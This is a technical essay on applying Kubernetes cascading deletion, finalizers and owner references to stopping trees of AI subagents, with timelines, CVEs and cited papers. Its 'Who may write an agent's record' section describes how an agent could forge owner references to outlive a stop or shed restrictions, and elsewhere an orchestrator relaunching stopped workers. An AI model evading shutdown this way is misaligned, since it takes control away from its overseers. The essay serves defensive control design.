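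Kubernetes' *Use Cascading Deletion in a Cluster* shows that the API server returns the owner's record, with the new timestamp and finalizer, for a foreground or orphaning request and returns "Success" for a background request.

In foreground deletion, the collector applies the same policy to dependents. If the user deletes O this way, C's record also gets the finalizer, because C has a dependent of its own. T's record then disappears first, followed by C's and then O's.

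In orphaning deletion, the collector has to edit O's dependents before O's record is removed. If O were removed first, C would refer to a missing owner, and the collector would delete C by its usual rule. The `orphan` finalizer keeps O's record in place while the collector removes O from C's list of owners. The collector changes only the objects that list O as an owner, so T still has C as its owner, and deleting C later would still delete T.

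According to Kubernetes, Jobs that users create directly are an exception, and deleting one orphans its Pods by default. kubectl still deletes the Pods, presumably because it requests background deletion unless the user chooses otherwise. A program that calls the API server directly and omits the policy would leave them behind. An agent platform should avoid this inconsistency, since users expect pressing "stop" in a browser to have the same result as typing a command.

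### Which dependents hold up the owner

The collector removes the `foregroundDeletion` finalizer when the owner has no dependents left with `blockOwnerDeletion` set to true. It deletes the other dependents too, but the owner's record can be removed before they are gone. The field is false by default, although controllers such as the Deployment controller set it to true automatically, according to the Kubernetes documentation. If someone writes an owner reference by hand and leaves the field out, the dependent can therefore outlast its owner's record, even in foreground deletion.

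A dependent counts as gone only when the API server has removed its record. Kubernetes uses this definition because a Pod's record disappears only after the kubelet has released the Pod's resources, and because some users need to reuse the names of deleted objects.

For agents, the field should be true on every link between an agent and the agent it works for. T's record can delay the deletion of C's record, but not O's. If C's reference to O had the field set to false, O's record could disappear while C was still waiting for T. With even one non-blocking link, the deletion of O's record would no longer guarantee that every agent below that link had stopped. False would suit a dependent that doesn't affect whether O has stopped, such as a saved log.

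### A timeline with O, C and T

In this invented example, the user deletes O. C takes 10 seconds to stop after it receives the order, and T takes 30. O's process ends instantly, the collector reacts instantly, and the platform orders an agent to stop as soon as its record has a deletion timestamp. A finalizer keeps each agent's record in storage until its process has ended.

| Time | Foreground | Background | Orphaning |
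|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 s | O's record remains; C and T are stopping | O is gone; C is stopping; T is working normally | O is gone; C and T are working normally |
| 10 s | O's and C's records remain; T is stopping | C is gone; T starts to stop | C and T are working normally |
| 30 s | Nothing remains | T is stopping, with 10 s to go | C and T are working normally |
| 40 s | Nothing remains | Nothing remains | C and T are working normally |

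Foreground deletion is 10 seconds faster here, even though it is the policy that makes the user wait. In background deletion, T can't enter the deletion queue until C's record is gone, so T isn't told to stop until C has finished stopping. In foreground deletion, the terminating mark reaches C and T almost immediately, so both stop at the same time.

Stopping a chain of agents takes the sum of their stopping times with background deletion, but only the longest of those times with foreground deletion. If five agents in a chain each need 10 seconds to stop, background deletion takes 50 seconds and foreground deletion takes 10.

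The difference hardly matters for a Kubernetes Deployment. Its ReplicaSet is only a record, with no process to stop, so it disappears immediately and the Pods all get their stop signals at about the same time. The difference matters for agents because C is both a running program and an owner. The platform could remove C's record without waiting for its process to stop. T would then get its stop signal sooner, but C would be running without a record.

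### Subagents launched during the shutdown

According to the Kubernetes design, foreground deletion is "best-effort". The collector looks for blocking dependents in its graph, and Kubernetes warns that the graph may not include a newly created dependent.

Suppose O takes 30 seconds to stop and launches another coder, D, shortly before it ends. The times are again invented:

- At 29.9 seconds, the platform stores D's record, which names O as its owner.
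- At 30 seconds, O's process ends. C and T have already stopped.
- At 30.1 seconds, the collector finds no blocking dependents in its graph and removes O's finalizer. O's record disappears.
- At 30.3 seconds, the notice about D reaches the collector.

The user sees at 30.1 seconds that O is gone and concludes that everything has stopped, but D is still running. The collector then finds that D's owner is missing and deletes D, so the mistake is temporary. The same delay can do more harm in orphaning deletion. If the collector misses D, D keeps its reference to O, and the collector later deletes D even though the user wanted to keep O's subagents.

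The opposite problem occurs if the collector detects every new subagent in time. If each one needs 30 seconds to stop and O launches another every 20 seconds, O always has a blocking dependent and its record is never deleted. An orchestrator might well keep launching replacements, because a worker that has just been told to stop can look like one that has failed.

Kubernetes reduces the risk in two ways. In the foreground design, the collector puts an owner back in the queue if its controller hasn't yet processed the latest change to the owner's record. The ReplicaSet controller also ignores a terminating ReplicaSet, so it creates no more Pods for it. The second measure works only if the controller cooperates. A platform could tell O to launch nothing more, but O may be the misbehaving agent.

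The platform itself should therefore block new launches first, by refusing to create a subagent if the owner named in the new record is missing or terminating. It has to check the owner and store the record in a single operation, because otherwise the user could stop O between the two steps.

With this rule, the platform can find all of O's subagents, provided that agents can't start other agents without the platform. Every subagent that names O had a record before the platform marked O's record as terminating, so a list of O's dependents read after the mark is complete. The platform then marks C and the others on the list, reads their dependents, and continues down to the last level. C can still launch agents until its own record is marked, but the platform reads C's dependents only after that, so the list includes them.

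Kubernetes has a similar check for namespaces. Trend Micro, a security company, describes a default setting, NamespaceLifecycle, that rejects new objects in a terminating namespace. An agent platform could apply this check to projects and individual owners.

### Circular ownership

Foreground deletion can deadlock if two objects are each listed as the other's owner. Creating this circle requires editing an existing object, because an owner reference includes the owner's UID, which nobody knows before the owner is created. Suppose O owns C, and someone mistakenly edits O's record so that C also owns O. If the user then deletes O in the foreground, each record waits for the other to be deleted.

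In the Kubernetes design, when two objects own each other, the garbage collector breaks the circle if it finds the foreground finalizer on one object and all its owners. It removes the finalizer from that object so that its record can be deleted, and the other object is then deleted too.

The test can also find a circle where there isn't one. If a user deletes C in the foreground and then deletes O the same way, C and its only owner both have the finalizer. The collector would release C's record while T was still stopping. The designers expected users not to delete objects in this order, but someone dealing with a faulty coder could easily stop the coder first and the orchestrator a few seconds later. (Read literally, the test would also match an ordinary foreground deletion of O, since C inherits the finalizer, so the working code presumably uses a narrower one.)

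Background deletion avoids this deadlock because O's record is removed without waiting for C. But circular ownership can still keep agents running. Suppose C's record lists both O and T as owners, and T's record lists C. After the user deletes O, C and T still own each other, so the collector leaves both in place, possibly forever.

The Kubernetes design treats circular ownership as a user error. An agent platform should reject any edit that would create it. Before making C the owner of O, the platform can follow the owner references upwards from C. If it reaches O, the edit would create a circle.

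### Deletions that never finish

A finalizer is useful only if some controller handles it. Kubernetes' *Using Finalizers to Control Deletion* gives the example of a ConfigMap, an object that stores settings, with a finalizer named `kubernetes` that no controller handles for ConfigMaps. When the user deletes it, kubectl prints that the ConfigMap is "deleted" but keeps waiting. The ConfigMap remains, with a deletion timestamp, until the user manually removes the finalizer.

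This can happen when someone uninstalls a controller before the objects that depend on it. *Kubernetes namespace stuck in Terminating*, a troubleshooting guide, lists this as one reason a namespace may never finish terminating. If C's record had the `repair-files` finalizer and the repair service no longer existed, C's record would be stuck, and in foreground deletion, so would O's.

Foreground deletion can stall because the garbage collector itself fails. *Deleted objects from webconsole marked with "foregroundDeletion" are never Garbage Collected* (Coma, 2018) describes an OpenShift cluster where objects deleted through the web console stayed in storage, although deletions from the command line worked. Jordan Liggitt explained that the collector couldn't list one type of object, so it never completed its graph and didn't process foreground deletions. Those objects were unreadable because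 the cluster had been upgraded without the required migration.

A stuck foreground deletion is a nuisance, but O remains listed as terminating. If the collector fails during a background deletion, O disappears while C and T keep running, and nothing is left in O's place to show the failure.

Repeating a foreground deletion request can also leave an object stuck. Red Hat's *Custom Resource is stuck if deleted repeatedly with PropagationPolicy Foreground* describes an object with a second finalizer of its own. The collector finished its part and removed the foreground finalizer, but the other one kept the object in storage. A second foreground request put the foreground finalizer back, and the collector didn't process the object again, so the object stayed even after someone removed the other finalizer. People press stop buttons more than once, so a second stop request on an agent platform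 should have no effect while the first is still in progress.

Removing a stuck finalizer by hand makes the record disappear but doesn't do the cleanup. The Kubernetes documentation advises against it unless someone understands the finalizer's purpose and has achieved it another way. If a finalizer on C was there to make sure C's access to the payment company's test account was withdrawn, removing it by hand would leave the access in place and delete the record that showed it.

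The platform should end an agent's process without waiting for the cleanup its finalizers require. C can stop after its 10 seconds while its record waits for the file repair. If the repair service is missing, the user has a stale record and some broken files, but no running agent. The alert for overdue deletions should also cover these records.

### Keeping some dependents and deleting others

The three policies treat all of an owner's dependents alike, but users often want to stop programs and keep their data. A StatefulSet, which manages Pods with fixed identities, has a separate setting for any claims, the objects that reserve storage volumes for its Pods. Kubernetes' *StatefulSets* describes the setting's two fields, each set to `Retain` or `Delete`. `whenDeleted` applies when a user deletes the StatefulSet, and `whenScaled` applies when a user reduces its number of Pods. The setting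 has been stable since version 1.32.

Kubernetes' *KEP-1847*, the design document, gives a reason for each combination:

| `whenDeleted` | `whenScaled` | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|
| Retain | Retain | Users who want the older behaviour, which is still the default |
| Delete | Retain | An application with a limited life that may need its volumes again when it grows |
| Retain | Delete | A user who wants to save money but sometimes deletes the StatefulSet and later restores it with its data |
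| Delete | Delete | A user who doesn't want to pay for any unused volume |

Kubernetes keeps the data by default, to protect it, rather than clean it up automatically. An unneeded volume costs money until someone deletes it, but lost data may be impossible to replace.

The setting works through ordinary owner references. If `whenDeleted` is `Delete`, the StatefulSet's controller adds the StatefulSet as an owner of each claim. If `whenScaled` is `Delete`, the controller makes a surplus Pod the owner of its claim just before deleting the Pod. If either field is `Retain`, the controller doesn't add the corresponding reference. The collector therefore needs no special rule for storage, and Kubernetes doesn't delete a Pod's data when the Pod's machine fails.

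The design also uses `blockOwnerDeletion` to set the order in a foreground deletion. The field is true for Pods and false for claims, so Kubernetes waits for the Pods to be deleted before it removes the StatefulSet object, but does not wait for the claims.

Users can change the setting at any time, but switching to `Retain` during a deletion may be too late to prevent data loss.

An agent platform could likewise distinguish subagents from what they produce. R's notes, C's working copy of the code and T's test results would each have a record, and stopping O would by default end the agents but keep those records. A separate setting could apply when O dismisses one surplus coder and continues with the rest. The user or platform should choose these settings when the agents start, so that someone who needs to stop O quickly doesn't have to decide which files to keep.

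### Choosing a policy for agents

Foreground deletion suits an emergency stop, such as when O's agents are damaging files or sending data where they shouldn't. The order reaches the whole tree without waiting for each level to finish, and O's record stays visible until the blocking subagents are gone. The platform should block new launches first and probably skip the agents' usual time to finish. In the example, that would prevent up to 30 seconds of further damage from T. However, C may leave the shop's code broken, and O's record may stay on the screen for a long time if the repair gets stuck. The screen should therefore show separately whether any agent is still running and whether any cleanup remains.

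The platform should stop O's process first, or at the same time as the others, even though O's record is deleted last. If O's process also stopped last, O could see its workers disappear and try to replace them.

Restrictions on the agents should outlast the agents. Kubernetes used to delete the contents of a namespace in a partly random order, and the Kubernetes security advisory *CVE-2024-7598* warns that Pods could briefly run without the network policies that limit their connections. It rates the fault as low severity. In *KEP-5080*, cici37 and thockin proposed a fixed order that deletes Pods before other resources, and this became stable in version 1.34. If T is misbehaving on a cloud machine, the platform should likewise keep T's network limits in force until T has stopped. A finalizer on the network policy, one of the advisory's suggested workarounds, would work here too.

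For an ordinary cancellation, background deletion is usually good enough. The user gets a reply immediately and can start another orchestrator under the same name. During its last 10 seconds, C can also keep using T, perhaps to check that the code still works. But T runs for 40 seconds instead of 30, and the delay could be much longer in a deep tree. The reported success covers only O, so the platform should keep listing the subagents that are still stopping. Someone who needs to know when a cloud machine will stop costing money should use foreground deletion.

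Orphaning deletion is for work that should outlast O, such as C's. But orphaning O's dependents would also keep R, which nobody needs any more. To keep only C, the platform should first replace O with a new owner in C's record, or remove the reference to O, and then delete O using background deletion.

If orphaning leaves C with no owner, the collector will never delete it. According to the Kubernetes documentation, Pods left behind by Jobs can slow a cluster down and in the worst case take it offline. Jobs can have a time limit, `activeDeadlineSeconds`, after which Kubernetes stops all their running Pods. An agent platform could require a new owner or a similar time limit before letting a user orphan C.

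## Dependents with more than one owner

S, the indexing agent, answers questions for both O and P, so its record should list both orchestrators as owners. According to *ObjectMeta*, Kubernetes' reference page for the metadata section, the collector deletes an object once all the owners in its list have been deleted. If the user deletes O, S keeps running because P's record still exists. If the colleague later deletes P, the collector deletes S.

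This works only if P is listed as an owner of S. The collector can't detect that P sends S questions, so if O were the only recorded owner, deleting O would delete S too. The platform should add the owner reference itself when it first connects an orchestrator to S.

### How the collector sorts the references

With several owners, the collector looks up each one and sorts the references into three groups:

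- **Existing owners.** An owner in an orphaning deletion still counts as existing until the collector has removed the references to it.
- **Missing owners.** There is no record with the right name and UID.
- **Waiting owners.** The owner is in a foreground deletion that hasn't finished.

If at least one owner exists, the collector keeps the dependent and removes its references to missing and waiting owners. Otherwise it deletes the dependent. For S, this gives the following results:

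| O | P | What the collector does |
|---|---|---|
| exists | exists | Nothing |
| missing | exists | Keeps S and removes its reference to O |
| waiting | exists | Keeps S and removes its reference to O, so that O's deletion can finish |
| missing | missing | Deletes S |
| waiting | missing | Deletes S in the foreground, while O's record waits |
| missing | lookup failed | Tries again later |

According to the Kubernetes design for foreground deletion, the collector must remove a reference to a waiting owner. Otherwise, S could delay O's deletion until the colleague had finished with P. Removing a reference to a missing owner is only cleanup.

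As a result, a completed foreground deletion of O no longer means that all of O's subagents have stopped. S may still be running, possibly on O's last request. S's list of owners no longer includes O, so the platform should record the connection elsewhere and tell the user that S is continuing for P.

Sharing is harder if orchestrators O and P belong to different projects and the platform copies the Kubernetes namespace rules. If the agent they share, S, is in O's payment project, Kubernetes would treat its reference to P as absent, so deleting O would delete S while P was using it. If S were moved outside all projects, it would keep running after both orchestrators had gone, because the collector can't delete an object outside all namespaces if its owner reference names a kind that belongs in one. Kubernetes issues a warning in both cases, but a platform that shares agents between projects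 would need a different rule.

### O's work inside S

When the user deletes O, S might have all of these:

- an unfinished search through the payment code, which O requested
- a helper, H, that S launched for that search
- an access token that O supplied for the payment company's private documentation
- a half-finished update of the index, which O requested but P would also use
- two questions in its queue, one from O and one from P

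The owner references apply to S as a whole, so they don't show which of these belong to O. The collector keeps S, and everything S is doing continues by default. H also continues because its owner, S, still exists.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a similar case. A remote worker has authority from two sources, A and B. Its work for A has left a message in a durable queue and a reservation with an outside provider. The shutdown software receives confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes A's token and detects that the local process has exited, but the worker can still pick up the message and act on the reservation. Deleting the worker would destroy valid work for B, but leaving it unchanged could let it keep using A's authority.

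Cluster API has a shared object that needs a more detailed record than owner references provide. The project's guidance is that several owners on one object "should be exceptional", but its own ClusterResourceSetBinding can have many. A ClusterResourceSet is a group of settings and secrets that Cluster API applies to matching clusters. Each cluster has a binding, which is owned by every set that applies to the cluster. OKD's *ClusterResourceSetBinding* shows that the binding also lists the sets, the resources in each, and whether Cluster API has applied them. S could have a similar list of orchestrators and the jobs it is doing for each.

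Such a list can lose entries when several owners update it at once. In Cluster API's *Race condition in CRS controller results in ovewriting updates*, a user reports creating several ClusterResourceSets for the same cluster. Cluster API applied them all, but their updates to their shared binding overwrote each other, and some list entries and owner references went missing. If S's record lost its reference to P this way, deleting O would delete S while P still needed it.

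Kubernetes guards against this with a `resourceVersion` on every record, which changes with each update. A program can ask the API server to reject its update if the record has changed since the program read it. If the update is rejected, the program reads the record again and retries. An agent platform should require this check for every change to S's owners or jobs.

### One parent per subagent

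In *When Child Inherits*, Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) model how a compromised agent can affect others. They assume that every subagent has exactly one parent, so no agent is shared. If every agent can also trace its parents back to a single main agent, the agents form a tree. Every agent below O then exists only because of O, so a platform that stops O can stop everything below it without checking for other owners.

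They make this assumption because a session stays within one conversation window, such as a WhatsApp chat. Information is isolated in each window, so they consider it impractical for several parents to use the same subagent. This is reasonable for a chat agent, but S takes questions from any orchestrator through a queue. Cai and colleagues also say their model doesn't cover whether an agent runs as a background service, as S does.

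S could still fit into a tree if a third agent, M, were the parent of O, P and S. Stopping O would then leave S running for P. But S would keep running until M stopped, even after O and P had both finished. The platform also still couldn't identify which of S's jobs came from O.

### Either owner or both

Zhu and Wang allow agents to share a worker, and they track the authority behind each task, credential and queued message separately. They call a source of authority a root. In this example, O and P can stand for the authority that the user and the colleague gave their orchestrators.

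For each piece of work, the platform records its minimal sufficient root sets. A set is sufficient if its roots together are enough to authorise the work, and minimal if removing any root would make it insufficient. Two of S's jobs show the difference:

- **Updating the index.** O and P may each read the shop's code and request an update, so either is enough. The sets are {O} and {P}. The set {O, P} is also sufficient, but it isn't minimal.
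- **Tracing failed payments.** S compares payment records that only O may read with customer logs that only P may read. The job needs both permissions, so its only set is {O, P}.

After the user stops O, a job can continue only if one of its sets excludes O and all the roots in that set are still valid. The index update has the set {P}, so it can continue. The payment job has no such set, so it must stop.

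Kubernetes owner references can express only the first case. An object that lists O and P as owners survives while either exists. Listing O alone wouldn't work for the payment job, because the job would continue after the colleague stopped P. Adding intermediate objects doesn't help, because each of them also survives while any one of its owners exists, so the payment job would still need only one of the orchestrators. A separate controller could watch both O and P and delete the job when either disappeared.

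The gap widens with more owners. With two roots, Kubernetes can express three of the four possible combinations of minimal sets: O alone, P alone, or either. With three roots it can express 7 of 18, and with four, 15 of 166. Most real jobs would probably need only the simplest combinations, but Kubernetes can't express "both" even with two owners.

For the work inside S, the root sets give these answers:

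| Work or access | Minimal sufficient root sets | After the user stops O |
|---|---|---|
| Index update | {O}, {P} | Can continue under P |
| O's search and its helper, H | {O} | Must end |
| O's access token | {O} | The platform withdraws it |
| O's queued question | {O} | The platform removes it |
| P's queued question | {P} | Continues unchanged |
| Tracing failed payments | {O, P} | Must end |

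Someone has to supply these sets, and S shouldn't be trusted to write its own. The platform could derive most of them from who sent the request and which permissions the job uses. If the sets are missing or ambiguous, Zhu and Wang's method classifies the work as unknown rather than as safe to continue.

### Rebinding work to the remaining owner

The index update could run under P's authority, but it started under O's. Zhu and Wang therefore record which root set each piece of work is currently using. Before the update can continue without O, the platform has to rebind it, which means switching it to another set:

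1. The platform picks a set from the job's list that excludes O and contains only valid roots. Here that is {P}.
2. It repeats the permission check using P's current authority.
3. In a single operation, it replaces {O} with {P} in the job's record. The remaining task and the limits on its effects stay exactly the same.
4. It issues a receipt for the change, which nobody can reuse for another job.

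Keeping the task unchanged prevents S from using the switch to start something larger under P's authority. Rebinding a job doesn't automatically rebind the subagents working on it. If S had launched a helper for the index update, that helper would need its own receipt or have to be part of the same operation. Zhu and Wang tested one case of a switch from A to B and one case of work that needed both. Their program let the work continue after the switch, but rejected the work that needed both when it presented only B.

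The Kubernetes collector makes none of these checks when it removes S's reference to O. It checks that P exists, but not that P is allowed to do what S is doing. The colleague might also have to pay for an expensive index update that the user requested. A platform could ask the colleague before rebinding work above a certain cost, and pause the work until the colleague answers.

Rebinding can't remove what S has already learned. If S has read the payment company's private documentation, the text may still be in its conversation after the platform withdraws O's token, and S could use it in an answer to P. Zhu and Wang explicitly don't guarantee that such information is erased.

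### One session per owner

The platform could avoid much of this by splitting S into two sessions, S-O for O and S-P for P. Each session would have one owner and its own conversation, queue and credentials. Deleting O would delete S-O and the helper it launched, while S-P continued as before. O's private documents would never enter S-P's conversation. The credentials must be separate because withdrawing a shared token would also interrupt P.

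If building one shared index costs $5, splitting it into separate indexes for ten orchestrators would cost $50. The copies can also become inconsistent as the code changes. Cai and colleagues describe a similar problem when a subagent starts with a copy of its parent's memory and doesn't receive later corrections. And if the user stops O while S-O is halfway through an index update, the work is lost even if P needs it.

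The platform can avoid most of the duplication by sharing the stored index and keeping the sessions separate. The index's record would list O and P as owners, and the Kubernetes rule would work well because the index is only data, with no queue, credentials or running jobs. The index should contain only code that both orchestrators may read. Each update should go into a new copy that replaces the old one when complete, so stopping S-O partway through an update can't leave P with a damaged index.

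Splitting doesn't work for the payment job, because S-O can't read the customer logs and S-P can't read the payment records. If S-P sent the logs to S-O, P's private data would end up in O's session. A third session could have both permissions, but it would have to end when either orchestrator stopped, and owner references can't specify that rule.

For an agent like S, separate sessions with a shared index are probably the best default. Rebinding is worth the extra records when a job is too long or expensive to restart. A job that needs both owners should have its own short-lived session, which the platform should end as soon as either owner stops.

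## Wrong, missing and forged ownership records

The garbage collector reads an object's stored record before deleting the object, to avoid acting on stale information, but it can't check whether the record is true. Before Kubernetes 1.20, a wrong owner reference on one object could make the collector delete other objects whose references were correct.

### How one wrong reference deleted other objects

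Developers discussed this fault in Kubernetes issue 65200. Yu (2019) asked in *Garbage collector behavior on invalid ownerReferences for existing uids across namespaces* whether the extra checks in a fix would slow the collector down. Over the following months, others in the thread reported problems the fault had caused them. Michael Morello described a user who copied objects to another namespace and kept their owner references. When the program that runs the collector restarted, the collector deleted storage claims in the original namespace.

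The thread points to the collector's cache of absent owners. Suppose an owner named "db" has the UID 5f10 and a storage claim, both in namespace A, and a user copies the claim to namespace B:

1. The collector checks the copy. An owner reference has no namespace field, so the collector looks for "db" in B.
2. It finds nothing there and adds 5f10 to the cache.
3. It checks the original claim in A, finds 5f10 in the cache, and deletes the claim without looking for "db" in A.

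Caching UIDs was unsafe, even though Kubernetes never reuses them, because the collector had looked for the owner in the wrong place. Morello suggested storing the namespace with the UID. Jordan Liggitt, who wrote the eventual fix, thought the cache would probably also need the owner's API group and kind.

A restart matters because the collector rebuilds its graph. While the collector is running, the graph usually already has a node for the real owner, so the wrong reference does no visible harm. After a restart, the collector may read the copy before the owner and create a placeholder for the owner with the wrong namespace.

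One team was writing an operator, a controller that installs and manages a particular application. Namespaces that the operator had created sometimes disappeared after restarts, although no user had asked for this and the operator's code contained no delete requests. The team turned up the API server's logging, waited for the next disappearance, and found that the garbage collector had sent the delete request. The team had made a namespaced object the owner of each namespace. This reference was invalid because a namespace is cluster-scoped, and a cluster-scoped object can't have a namespaced owner. It had seemed to work because deleting the owner did delete its namespaces. The Kubernetes documentation didn't mention the restriction until February 2019.

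Robson (2020), in *DaemonSet with existing owner garbage collected*, logged a similar deletion. The storage software Trident had a DaemonSet, an object that runs a Pod on every suitable machine. The collector first found that the DaemonSet's owner existed and left the DaemonSet alone. Four minutes later it looked up the same owner with a blank namespace, and less than a second after that it deleted the DaemonSet, although the owner still existed. Storage volumes disconnected, but no data was lost. The blank namespace suggests that some cluster-scoped object had named the same owner. Maciej Szulik, who handled the report, connected the deletion to the faults that version 1.20 was due to fix.

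### From viewing to deleting

Ben Browning, whose team had also lost objects, warned in issue 65200 that any user could turn permission to view an object into permission to delete it. Liggitt replied that an owner reference never causes the owner to be deleted. That narrowed the attack, but the owner's other dependents were still at risk.

Suppose an attacker can read objects in namespace A but can create them only in B. The attacker reads the record of a storage claim in A, which includes the name and UID of the claim's owner, and creates an object in B with the same owner reference. If the collector checks the new object first, it marks the owner as absent and may then delete the claim, using a permission the attacker lacks.

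Other privileged programs have similar weaknesses. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Bulkhead*, examined 2,268 Kubernetes operators and found that more than 14% were potentially vulnerable to users who write a reference in their own namespace and have the operator act on it outside that namespace. The references studied were not specifically owner references. An agent platform's cleaner would also need wide permissions, so anyone who can write the ownership records can use those permissions through it.

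### Why the API server accepts false references

The obvious remedy, having the API server reject a reference to an owner that doesn't exist, is difficult to implement. Daniel Smith, another developer in the thread, explained that a cluster can combine several API servers, and the one that receives the request may have no information about the one that stores the owner. Kubernetes' *KEP-2336* adds that an owner reference gives the owner's kind, but one kind can correspond to several types of stored resource, so a program has to make network calls to find out which one is meant. Network trouble could therefore prevent the check.

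Liggitt considered the necessary changes too risky for version 1.17, and the fix did not ship until 1.20. The API server still accepts false references, but the collector now applies the namespace rule consistently. It deletes a namespaced object whose only owner is in another namespace, and it does not delete a cluster-scoped object with a namespaced owner. In both cases, the false reference no longer affects other objects.

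The operator team's namespaces would now survive a restart, but they would also survive the deletion of their owner, so someone would have to remove them by hand. The release notes, quoted in *Starting kubernetes 1.20 there has been a change regarding ownerReferences*, mention a tool that finds invalid references before an upgrade. Red Hat's *Backport "Use spec.Namespace to prevent collisions rather than ownerRef"* describes invalid references in its commercial Knative product, where cluster-scoped objects failed to deploy from version 1.20 onwards because they had namespaced owners.

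An agent platform that keeps all its records in one database can check the owner when it stores a new subagent's record. If it lets outside services launch agents and keep their own records, it will run into Smith's problem.

### Damaged records

A reference can also be correct when written and become wrong later. In *Mutiny! How does Kubernetes fail, and what can we do about it?*, Barletta, Cinque and colleagues (2024) deliberately corrupted a test cluster's data. The cluster ran version 1.27.4 on one control-plane machine and four worker machines. For each experiment, they rebuilt the cluster and had it deploy an application, enlarge one, or move one off a failed machine. They then interfered once with the data on its way from the API server to the key-value store, by flipping a bit, substituting a wrong value or dropping a message.

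They ran 8,782 of these experiments. About 68% had no noticeable effect on how the cluster ran its applications, and in about 24% an application ended up with too many or too few resources. In 282 experiments (about 3%), the whole cluster was affected. In 245 of those, the cluster could no longer respond properly to changes, and in the other 37, the applications or the services they relied on failed across the cluster.

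The paper's most quoted figure is that 51% of critical failures came from errors in fields that link objects to each other. The abstract applies this figure to cluster-wide failures, but the underlying count also includes cases where a single application became unreachable. That count is 187 injections, and the total appears as 360 in one passage and 377 in another, which gives 52% or 50%.

Owner references are only part of that half. The linking fields also include labels and selectors, and the paper doesn't count them separately. In its most dramatic example, one flipped bit in a label stopped a controller from matching its own Pods, so it created new ones endlessly, and these pushed other applications off the machines. A further 124 injections hit names, namespaces and UIDs, which owner references rely on. Barletta and colleagues also aimed extra injections at fields that had already caused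 critical failures, so the percentages partly reflect that choice. The study is good evidence that links between records are a weak point, but its results don't measure how dangerous a damaged owner reference is by itself.

An agent platform could fail much like the runaway controller. Suppose the platform must keep three coders working for O, and C's record loses its reference to O. The platform counts two coders and launches another. C keeps running, and if the new coders' records also lose their references, the platform keeps launching more. A limit on the total number of agents in a project would contain this, provided it also counts agents without an owner.

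Storing more copies of the records would not have helped. Barletta and colleagues repeated the critical injections on a cluster with three control-plane machines and saw no significant difference, because all three stored the same wrong value. In more than 85% of the experiments, the user received no error message. The API server's validation also missed some values that were well formed but wrong. A reference to P instead of O would be one such value. Barletta and colleagues recommend logging changes to these fields, so that someone can reverse them, and adding redundancy codes. These codes can reveal a flipped bit, but they wouldn't detect a false owner that an agent writes on purpose.

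### Who may change an owner reference

Kubernetes' designers added `blockOwnerDeletion` to stop users from holding up the deletion of other people's objects. In their design, if a user sets the field to true without permission to delete the owner, the API server rejects the change with error 422.

The check now belongs to an optional part of the API server called OwnerReferencesPermissionEnforcement. As Kubernetes describes it, there are two rules:

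- Changing an object's owner references requires permission to delete that object.
- Changing `blockOwnerDeletion` requires permission to update the owner's finalizers.

The first rule is needed because anyone can get an object deleted by replacing its owners with one that doesn't exist. The second rule makes sense because a blocking dependent delays its owner's removal much as a finalizer does. Another page of the Kubernetes documentation still describes the older requirement, which was permission to delete the owner.

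Neither rule applies in a standard cluster, because this check isn't on the list of defaults for Kubernetes 1.36. Red Hat's OpenShift turns it on. One user reported that Capsule, a tool for dividing a cluster among teams, failed on OpenShift because it lacked permission to set `blockOwnerDeletion`. Such failures may be one reason the check is still optional.

The gap led to a security fault in 2025. Herz (2025), in *[Security Advisory] CVE-2025-5187*, explains that a machine in the cluster could change its own Node object but had no permission to delete it. An attacker who controlled the machine could add an owner reference pointing to a nonexistent object, and the garbage collector would delete the Node. The machine could then recreate its Node with different labels or taints (marks that keep certain Pods away), removing restrictions that an administrator had placed on it. Kubernetes rated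 the fault as medium severity and fixed it by preventing machines from changing their own owner references, which a healthy machine never needs to do.

### Who may write an agent's record

T could use the same trick. If its record limited it to the test server, T could name a nonexistent owner, wait for the platform to delete the record, and register again without the limit. It could also add P as a second owner, so that it would keep running after the user stopped O. A compromised agent might do either on an attacker's instructions, and an ordinary agent might add a second owner to finish its tests.

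An agent should not be able to change its own owner, and the platform should write the owner reference when it launches a subagent. When agent C asks for a tester, the platform identifies C from its credentials and records it as the tester's owner. C should not be able to supply a different owner or leave the field empty.

Cai and colleagues propose a registry that records each subagent's capabilities and tools at launch and never changes them afterwards. A parent can't give a subagent anything the parent doesn't have. A fixed record suits permissions well, but a subagent's owner sometimes has to change, as when the user hands C to a new orchestrator. The platform should make that change only at the request of someone with authority over C.

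The platform should require the colleague's agreement as well as authority over C. When a user adds an owner to a dependent, Kubernetes checks whether the user may delete the dependent. It requires no permission from whoever controls the new owner, unless the dependent is to block that owner's deletion. On an agent platform, this rule would let someone attach C to P without the colleague's knowledge. The colleague might have to pay for C, and C would keep running until P ended.

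### Who may stop whom

An ownership record also determines who can stop an agent. In Kubernetes, someone with permission to delete an owner can make the garbage collector delete the owner's dependents, even without permission to delete them directly. Likewise, if the platform records O as the owner of C, everyone who can stop O can also stop C.

The agents themselves need a narrower rule. Cai and colleagues allow agent *a* to terminate agent *b* only under this condition:

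```
Terminate(a, b)  ⇒  kill ∈ κ(a)  and  ((a, b) ∈ E  or  a = a₀)
```

Here κ(*a*) is the set of *a*'s capabilities, E is the set of parent-child links, and a₀ is the root, the main agent at the top of the tree. Agent *a* may stop *b* only if *a* has the capability to stop agents and is either *b*'s direct parent or the root. If O is the root, it may stop R, C and T. C may stop T, and R may stop none of them. One of the platforms that Cai and colleagues tested did not follow this rule.

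Their explanation of the formula is slightly broader, because it lets a direct parent stop any of its descendants. If T launched a helper, C could stop the helper directly under the explanation but not under the formula. The formula is probably enough for a platform with cascading deletion, because C can still stop the helper by stopping T.

The platform has to look up the parent-child link when C asks to stop T, because C had no subagents when the platform registered its capabilities. The rule is therefore only as reliable as the links. If R could record itself as C's parent, it would gain the right to stop C.

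The rule also assumes that each subagent has one parent, so it doesn't settle whether O may stop S while P is using it. O should be able to end only its own connection to S. The rule doesn't apply to users and administrators, who need a way to stop any agent they are responsible for, whatever the records contain.

### Which mistake is worse

If T has no record, it can keep running after the user stops O. If C's record names the wrong owner, the platform may kill C while its real owner still needs it.

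An agent that wrongly survives does more damage the longer it runs. Leaving it running is the worse mistake if it can spend money, send messages or change files, and worst of all if the user stopped O because its agents were misbehaving. There may also be nobody looking for T, since it doesn't appear on any list.

Wrongly killing an agent is worse when its work is hard to replace or when others depend on it. C might lose hours of work and leave the shop's code broken. Somebody usually notices the mistake, because O is waiting for C's results. But if the platform mistakenly kills an agent that watches for problems and reports only when it finds one, people may take its silence to mean that nothing is wrong.

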